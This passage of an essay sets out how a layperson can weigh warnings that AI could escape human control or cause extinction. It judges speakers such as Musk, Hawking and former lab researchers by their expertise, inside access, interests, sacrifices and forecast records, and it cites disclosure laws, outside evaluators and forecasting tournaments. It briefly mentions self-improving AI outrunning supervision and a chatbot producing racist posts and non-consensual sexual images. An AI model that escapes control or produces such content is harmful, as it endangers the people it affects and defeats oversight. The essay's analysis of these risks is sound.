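But they depend very little on such secrets. His mechanism, a machine that repeatedly improves itself, had been in print since Good's paper of the 1960s. He had also discussed the subject with people who knew it well. Stuart Russell, with whom he wrote the May 2014 article, is a co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. The article also makes a claim within Hawking's own field, that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain does. Three of its four authors were physicists,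 and they were fully expert on that question.

The claim supports only the first premise, that people can build machines far more capable than themselves. Hawking had no special knowledge of whether such machines would acquire dangerous goals or whether people could control them. A listener who knows him as a genius about black holes may assume that he had worked out these questions too.

### What Musk could have known

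Musk's ties to AI companies have changed several times. He invested in the British AI company DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, and has said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and left its board in February 2018, a few months before it released its first GPT language model. He founded xAI in 2023.

| Warning | Musk's position at the time | What he could have seen that the public could not |
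|---|---|---|
| October 2014, "biggest existential threat" | Had been an investor in DeepMind until nine months earlier | DeepMind's unpublished work up to the sale, and whatever his contacts told him later |
| January 2015, open letter on AI research | The same | Much the same |
| March 2023, letter calling for a pause | Had left OpenAI's board five years earlier; was just setting up xAI | Probably little, apart from what friends and new recruits told him |
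| 2024 and February 2025, estimates of 10% to 20% | Owner of xAI | xAI's unreleased models, test results and plans |
| April to October 2026, warnings about extinction and control | The same | The same, but not the internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |

Musk has used his access as an argument. In November 2014 he posted a comment on the website Edge, which he or the site soon removed, saying that people without direct exposure to companies like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving. An investor could have had good grounds for that claim about the present. He also said in the comment that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. His exposure to DeepMind was much weaker support for this warning. The company's best-known system at the time had learned to play old Atari video games and could beat a human expert at three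 of the seven it tried. Nobody could have learned from it whether people would be able to control a superintelligence, and DeepMind had already published the results.

The main idea of Musk's warning dates from before OpenAI or xAI existed, and it barely changed as his access to AI laboratories grew. If he had seen something decisive at xAI, he would probably have mentioned a new detail, such as a test result or a kind of behaviour. His 2026 interviews rely on chimpanzees, a film and a hypothetical nuclear launch, which anyone could have cited. This suggests that he believes the general argument, and that his warnings add little evidence from inside a laboratory. He may know more than he says, and companies have reasons to keep their results secret.

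Owning an AI company is also different from doing its research. Musk can ask xAI's engineers anything, but he depends on what they notice and choose to tell him. MacKenzie would expect people in roughly that position to be the most certain. Musk deserves more attention than Hawking would on xAI's unreleased models, but he has only a small advantage on whether people could ever regain control from a superintelligence.

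### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who judge questions in fields outside their expertise. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, against the findings of medical researchers. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. They often fail to notice this because being right about their own subject has made them confident, and they know too little about the new one to recognise their mistakes.

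Hawking was trespassing, in this sense, whenever he gave his own judgment about how a superintelligent machine would behave. But Ballantyne also discusses questions that no single field can answer, and the existential threat from AI is clearly one, since it involves machine learning, computer security, biology, politics and ethics. A machine-learning researcher who says that governments will act in time is also trespassing, as is LeCun when he explains why people want to dominate one another. If trespassing disqualified a speaker, nobody could discuss the whole argument.

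Ballantyne advises experts to be more modest outside their fields, and says they can do better by learning the other field's methods or working with people who know them. A listener can check whether a speaker has done either. An outsider is worth hearing when they accurately pass on an argument that specialists make, including its conditions and doubts, because they may explain it better than the specialists do. It also helps if they say whose argument it is, so the listener can look up the original and its critics.

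By this standard, Hawking's 2014 article is better than his BBC interview later that year, because it credited Good and mentioned that people might learn to avoid the risks, both of which the interview left out. The article is a good starting point for a reader who wants to know Hawking's informed opinion.

If Hawking believed the argument only because Russell did, his agreement adds little to Russell's opinion, as in Goldman's example of a guru and his followers. Hawking mostly added an audience, plus some assurance that a very able scientist had thought about the reasoning and found no obvious mistake.

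### How inside information gets out

As of December 2026, several laws and arrangements give the public, or at least someone outside the companies, access to some of what AI companies know. A listener therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on what insiders choose to say in interviews.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and must report on those assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

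The public sees only part of this, because companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, and the summaries on internal models stay with officials. Each company also writes its own framework. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that its framework contains no binding rules about how it uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report an incident.

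Outside evaluators can find out more, but only if a company gives them access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial exercise, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it names, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November study of Anthropic was less open. Anthropic said it had removed evidence to avoid helping its competitors, and METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

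Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. No law requires this. Anthropic compares such evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that bank examiners work under much stricter rules of independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic offered one co-author of the November study a job during the project, which that person declined. METR's new rules would have required that co-author to withdraw from the work.

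The number of informed outsiders may also be shrinking. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser who had recently joined AI companies, partly because they thought they could not understand the technology from outside. Two of those economists, Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, co-wrote Anthropic's survey study. They presumably know more about AI than they did as professors, but they are no longer independent of the company.

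Governments can sometimes demand information that evaluators can only request. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission require documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 generally until officials had approved it for particular customers. Hashim calls this effectively a licensing system and notes that it had no defined standard of safety. Officials who delay a release this way probably know more about the model than the public does, but they don't have to explain what they found.

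Employees can also come forward. SB 53 forbids companies to punish staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify. It also does not cover going to a newspaper. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and that protection can extend to public statements if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent.

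Much of what insiders know still comes out informally. Some resign and speak, as David Robinson did after leading the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Others talk to journalists anonymously. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' best internal models can be safely released. With that many sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the story. But readers can't tell which sources had worked with the models and which had heard about them secondhand, or whether "unsafe" meant that criminals might misuse the models or that people might lose control of them.

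When a speaker says that the most alarming evidence is secret, a listener can ask who else has seen it. A regulator or outside evaluator with access may be able to confirm that it exists and supports the warning, even if they can't publish it. If nobody outside the speaker's company has seen it, the listener has only the speaker's word.

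## Weighing the speaker's interests

In the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, 5% of those with drug-company sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors. Some of that gap may not reflect bias, since a company may pay for a study only when it already expects a good result. Either way, praise in a company's study is weak evidence, because it was likely to appear whether or not the drug deserved it. The rare unfavourable study deserves more attention, because a company has no commercial reason to publish bad news about its own drug.

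A motive to warn about AI also weakens a warning by lowering its likelihood ratio, but it does not make the warning false. A builder who says that a roof is about to collapse may want to sell a new one, but the homeowner can still climb up and check the beams. Similarly, a speaker's motives matter mainly for the parts of the argument that a listener cannot check.

If only one of two rival experts has a distorting interest, and a novice knows nothing else that separates them, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other expert more. He adds that both experts often have such an interest. This is usually the case in disputes about AI.

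### What AI companies gain from warnings

One charge is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might overpower humanity sounds worth paying for. Sceptics think AI companies talk about the danger partly to make their systems seem all-powerful, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The warnings also grew louder while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggest that the companies wanted public favour, and a say in their own safety rules, just when they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the companies are also more comfortable discussing this danger than the military use of AI, which already kills people.

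A reputation for caution also helps a company hire. Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this with some approval, but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job.

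The other common charge is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A licence that costs a large AI company a tiny share of its revenue could be too expensive for a start-up. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) reported critics' objections that Altman's licensing proposals could give a few companies a near-monopoly. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed because, after many years of listening to companies' claims, he thought Clark and Amodei believed what they were saying.

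Anthropic replies that it has been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI says it recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Neither reply rules out a commercial motive, since a company can profit from a belief it sincerely holds. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti also quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but accuses the company of making it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

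Advertising is a weak explanation for where the argument came from. Good and Turing described the danger decades before companies sold chatbots, and academics with no AI company signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Advertising more plausibly explains why companies repeat the argument so often, and when they do it.

A reader can test the charge of regulatory capture by looking at what a company asks for. Rules that apply only to the largest developers, as most of California's SB 53 does, burden Anthropic more than a start-up. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a federal law that would let states go further and would not weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that. But the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while supporting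 regulation in public, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Drafts of bills and companies' letters to legislators are often public, so an outsider can look into this dispute more easily than most.

### The interests of people who play the danger down

Sacks worked for an administration that did not want new AI rules, and Albergotti calls his accusation a convenient one for the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" that helps China. AI has been a major source of American economic growth during his presidency, so slowing it down would hurt him politically. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes and sells the chips, and he publicly rebuked Amodei for wanting to restrict chip exports to China, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts.

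Meta was notably absent from the 2023 statement. LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, wrote that AI researchers mostly reacted to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming", according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. His job gave him a reason to say so, but he has since left Meta and still says much the same, so his salary there was probably not what convinced him. He also has a professional stake. He has argued for years that today's language models are the wrong design, so it would be awkward for him if they proved powerful enough to threaten anyone.

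Campaigners have interests as well. An organisation whose purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its donors stopped believing in the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares are selling a book. Goldman warns that researchers across a whole field may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because their funding depends on it. Evaluators may feel the opposite pressure. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation.

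AI companies can gain from reassurance as well as from alarm. Customers and regulators will not accept a product they expect to kill them. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe good management can make the risks acceptably small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to set an example. The most profitable message for such a company is therefore that AI is enormously powerful and is dangerous in careless hands, but that the company itself is careful.

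Listeners can use this to weigh each part of an executive's statement separately. They should give the least weight to "we are more careful than our competitors." If the same executive, or a senior employee, admits that the company does not know how to control what it is building, that admission deserves more weight because it undercuts the company's message.

### Musk as a competitor

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments. The letter argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Fortune, 2023). Dawn points out that Musk had registered his own new AI company before he signed. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes a Nevada filing of 9 March that lists him as the company's sole director. He had reportedly also bought thousands of processors and hired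 engineers for an AI project at Twitter.

A pause would have helped Musk by holding back OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, while his own company, which had no model yet, could keep hiring staff and buying chips. That does not prove he signed the letter for this reason, and more than 1,000 other people signed it too. But readers would have wanted to know about the company. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him in court three years later why he hadn't disclosed the company, Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to courtroom notes by Lopatto and Robertson (2026).

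Musk was in court because he had sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). When Savitt asked whether his worry about profit also applied to xAI, Musk agreed that it was a problem across the board.

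The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made the same point to his lawyers. She said that despite the risks, their client was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports OpenAI's view of the case, that Musk wanted to slow its growth and help xAI. Musk replied that xAI was much smaller and only "technically" a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*.

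Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Altman was a defendant with a lot to lose, so his account should be treated with some skepticism too. But Musk acknowledged that his plan would have given him sole power over decisions at first, though he said this would soon have changed. He had also written in a 2016 email that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving faster. He told the court he had only been speculating.

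DW reports that the jury found he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. The verdict therefore did not settle what his motives were.

Musk's conduct at xAI does not suggest that he is preoccupied with safety. Its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and generated sexual images of real people without their consent. At the trial he seemed not to know what a "safety card" was, although xAI publishes its own version of these reports. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Savitt also confronted him with his description of OpenAI's safety team as "jackasses". A person can be careless about offensive chatbots and sincerely afraid of superintelligence, but someone with that fear would normally want to know how the leading companies test their models.

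xAI cannot be the reason he began to warn people, because he started nine years before he founded it. Nor does he seem to base his warnings on anything he has learned there. His business interests bear much more on his proposals, such as who should pause and who can be trusted with the technology. A listener can discount those heavily and still take his general fear of AI as sincere.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

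If someone gives up money or a career to issue a warning, that is evidence that they are sincere and not seeking gain. It is weaker evidence that the warning is true, because people have also given up a great deal for mistaken beliefs. The size of the sacrifice can be hard to judge, since a resignation can bring fame, donations or a better job.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. He said he no longer thought general AI was decades away. At 75, after a long and well-paid career, he probably gave up less than a young researcher would have. But leaving also removed a conflict of interest, because he no longer had to consider how his remarks would affect Google. His later warnings therefore deserve somewhat more weight than the same words from a serving Google vice-president.

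David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Someone in Robinson's job would see the company's culture every week, so his complaint is better evidence about OpenAI than about whether AI will end humanity.

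### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read warning of this kind came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He claimed that his colleagues sincerely think AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He wrote that executives chose milder words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. He denied that any of this was a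 marketing stunt.

He was more specific in interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

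Three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented immediately. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that both companies saw the post as an opportunity to draw attention to their own safety work.

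Outsiders could confirm some of this. The three replies are good evidence that fear of extinction is common among Anthropic's safety staff, and Hubinger's and Marks's remarks about alignment do not flatter their employer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a July letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter supports a weaker claim about the wider industry, because the signers asked for the ability to slow down later and did not commit themselves to any view about extinction.

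Hubinger also agreed to less than it seems, because "within the next decade" runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves only about four years. A person could accept Hubinger's figure and still think Coxon's date is far too early.

Coxon did not name the executives, so outsiders could not check what they had told him in private. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but he did not reveal any misconduct, and his warning was mostly a forecast. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do.

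He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving the company. Employees must stay for six months before they own any shares, and he left after four, when Anthropic was about to be worth more than a trillion dollars. This is his own account, but Anthropic could easily have contradicted it. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI because he owned shares in it, but those shares gave him no obvious reason to say that OpenAI was gambling with people's lives.

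More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within days. Jan Leike's similar post, when he left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views. About a million people saw Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's timing was better because Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also describes the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

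### Anthropic's words and its conduct

A listener can also compare what a company says about the danger with what it does. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted this. He argued that six weeks was "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he promised to extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

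Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened, since only the company knew the original date and will decide when the work is finished. The one piece of outside support is that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale documents, filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have serious legal consequences. The critic therefore believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But this also means that the company had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk before announcing it as a new act of leadership.

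The delay may not have hurt Anthropic. Investors did not treat it as a disaster, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some of that rise probably came from index funds that had to buy the stock that day.

The training delay may barely reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model built by people who expect very fast progress (the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027), so the exact figure deserves little trust. It still illustrates that a sincere sacrifice can make hardly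 any difference.

Twelve days before the announcement, and the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signers that day. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage".

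Parts of the accusation are easy to confirm. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents this as a possible advantage over competitors. In February the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. But the statement is a judgment of the company's conduct and, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out, not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

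Some of the signers have interests of their own, including co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Verdon could sign the statement alongside people who want to slow AI down because signers did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. Their agreement is therefore evidence about Anthropic's reputation, but it adds almost nothing to the case for or against an existential threat.

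A company can race to build a technology and still be afraid of it. Coxon's explanation is that people who are sure a competitor will build it anyway, and less carefully, may join a race they wish nobody had started. This reasoning is also very convenient for them. Anthropic's conduct fits both sincere fear and commercial ambition, and probably reflects some of each.

### Two warnings in numbers

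Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI companies' present course leads to an existential catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Then an executive whose company gains from such warnings gives one. The listener guesses there is a 60% chance that such an executive would give the warning if the danger were real, and a 40% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

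Suppose instead that the listener hears from one particular employee, chosen in advance, who resigns and warns the public. Few people do this, so the listener guesses that the chance of it is 0.3% if the danger is real and 0.05% if it is not. Both chances are small, but the first is six times the second, so the listener's estimate that the danger is real rises from 10% to 40%.

All these frequencies are invented, and other guesses give very different answers:

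| What the listener hears and assumes | Chance of the warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive warns, and profits from it | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| An executive warns, and would do so regardless | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| An executive warns, and loses customers by it | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| One particular employee resigns and warns | 0.3% | 0.05% | 6 | 40% |
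| At least one of 1,000 employees does so | 95% | 39% | 2.4 | 21% |
| One particular employee does so, but the company attracts worried people | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 14% |

The fifth row is more realistic than the fourth. The public heard about Coxon because he resigned, and it would have heard about any colleague who did the same. If 1,000 employees decide independently, these guesses imply a 39% chance that at least one will resign with a warning even if there is no danger. With 5,000 employees, the ratio falls to about 1.1, so the news should hardly change the listener's mind.

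In the last row, the employee makes the same sacrifice as in the fourth, but the company has hired many people who were already afraid of AI. Such people might resign almost as often if their fears were mistaken. The sacrifice still shows that they mean what they say, but their warning is no stronger evidence that AI is dangerous than that of the executive who profits.

Someone who hears both the executive's warning and the news of the resignation can multiply 1.5 by 2.4, and arrive at about 29%, only if the two warnings are independent evidence. If the employee learned the argument from the executive, or both learned it from the same book, the second warning adds less and the answer should be closer to 21%.

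## Checking past forecasts

A track record is potentially a layperson's best tool, because anyone can compare a dated forecast with what happened, whereas they have to guess at a speaker's motives. For example, it takes a specialist to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe, but anyone there can check the prediction when the date arrives. Goldman adds that many expert answers are too specific to be lucky guesses, as when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands.

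Forecasts about AI are usually easy to get right by luck, because many people make them and the answer is often yes or no. If 1,000 people guess at random on five such questions, about 31 will get all five right and may become famous for their foresight.

### How to check a record

A reader can start by collecting a speaker's dated forecasts in their original wording. Failures take more effort to find than successes, because people like to remind others of their successes. A forecast also counts as a failure if the speaker later changed its date.

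The next step is to compare the forecasts with a rule that requires no expertise, such as "nothing will change". In a desert city where it rains 18 days a year, someone who predicts dry weather every day will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the weather.

Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Someone may be good at predicting what AI will be able to do but bad at predicting when people will use it, and neither skill guarantees good judgment about whether AI will escape human control.

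### Musk on self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts are easy to check because he makes many and usually gives dates. Three of his forecasts about self-driving cars did not come true. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he said there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road "next year for sure".

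Of the 32 forecasts about self-driving Teslas that Elon Musk made from 2013 onwards and that fell due by the end of 2025, 28 failed outright, three were partly right and one was right. The correct one, that a car would drive itself from the factory to a buyer's home in June 2025, was made only a few weeks ahead. Many of the 28 failures repeat the same forecast with a later date, so they are not independent. Still, a yearly prediction that Tesla owners would have to keep watching the road for another twelve months would have been right every time.

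That simple rule would have missed some progress. In January 2026 Tesla began running a few robotaxis in Austin with no human monitor on board, which Musk had repeatedly promised for the end of 2025 (Diario Libre's *Algunos robotaxis de Tesla operan finalmente sin supervisión humana, anuncia Elon Musk* (2026)). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that by September the fleet had driven a million miles without supervision, while its competitor Waymo had driven more than 200 million. By November the service was running without supervisors in eight cities, whereas Musk had predicted "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year.

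Ordinary Tesla owners still do not have unsupervised driving. In April 2026 Musk said they would probably get it in the last quarter of the year. By October Tesla's head of AI software expected some of the first customer cars to have it around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). In December Musk told shareholders he would be "shocked" if it did not work everywhere on Earth in 2027, and said he was "99% confident" it would work everywhere (*Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026)). Going only by his record, a listener would put the chance that he is right about 2027 nearer to 10%, and might raise that somewhat because driverless Teslas now exist.

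### Musk on AI overtaking people

Musk has also given dates for AI becoming smarter than any one person, and smarter than everyone together. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports the April 2024 forecast. The 2026 forecasts come from two NDTV articles, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* and *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*, and from Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such predictions, includes the August forecast.

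| When Musk spoke | Smarter than any one person | Smarter than everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | About 2029 |
| February 2025 | No date | 2029 or 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 | 2030 or 2031 |
| June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | No date |
| July 2026 | No date | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | End of 2027, for anything done digitally | No date |

Marcus complains that Musk has pushed the first date back from 2025 to 2027. The second date has also moved, since it was five years away in both April 2024 and July 2026.

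Even so, Musk's record on AI is better than his record on cars. At the end of 2025 AI still did many kinds of mental work worse than a competent person, so his first forecast failed on any ordinary reading. But within another year AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Someone who believed Musk in 2024 would have been less surprised by the AI of 2026 than someone who expected chatbots to stay much as they were.

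Musk has rarely put a date on the danger itself. The main exception is a deleted comment from November 2014, in which he said there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, nothing had happened on the scale he seems to have meant. He could reply that he had only mentioned a risk, but a forecast that vague can hardly fail. His record is a good reason to expect his dates to be too early, including his suggestion that humans will have lost control by 2036, but it is little help in judging whether they will eventually lose it.

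### Hinton on radiologists, and the sceptics on AI

In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals use AI to help read scans but still need radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field. That year Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

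Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes performing procedures and advising other doctors. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, patients would now be waiting longer for their results. His forecast for radiology was too early, but he later decided that general AI would arrive sooner than the 30 to 50 years he had once expected.

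Sceptics have often underestimated AI progress. In January 2022 LeCun said that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun may still be right that they understand the physical world poorly, but they soon passed the test he chose. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT scored a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably get A grades on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm within three months.

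Marcus was right to doubt Musk's date of 2025, and twice offered to bet him a million dollars that Musk's forecasts would fail. But AI may pass some of Marcus's own tests. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. One is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and nearly half of the papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 already came with proofs in that form. Others, such as writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, look harder.

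In these examples, the enthusiasts underestimated how long AI would take to change roads and hospitals, and the sceptics thought it would take longer to pass tests than it did. A reader can allow for both errors, since AI may well gain a new ability earlier than a sceptic predicts but affect everyday life later than a company's founder predicts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to combine track records with expert knowledge ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers.

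Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers couldn't pay them for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting one another's answers. The institute's summary of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, suggests this may be because superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts.

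The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
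| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

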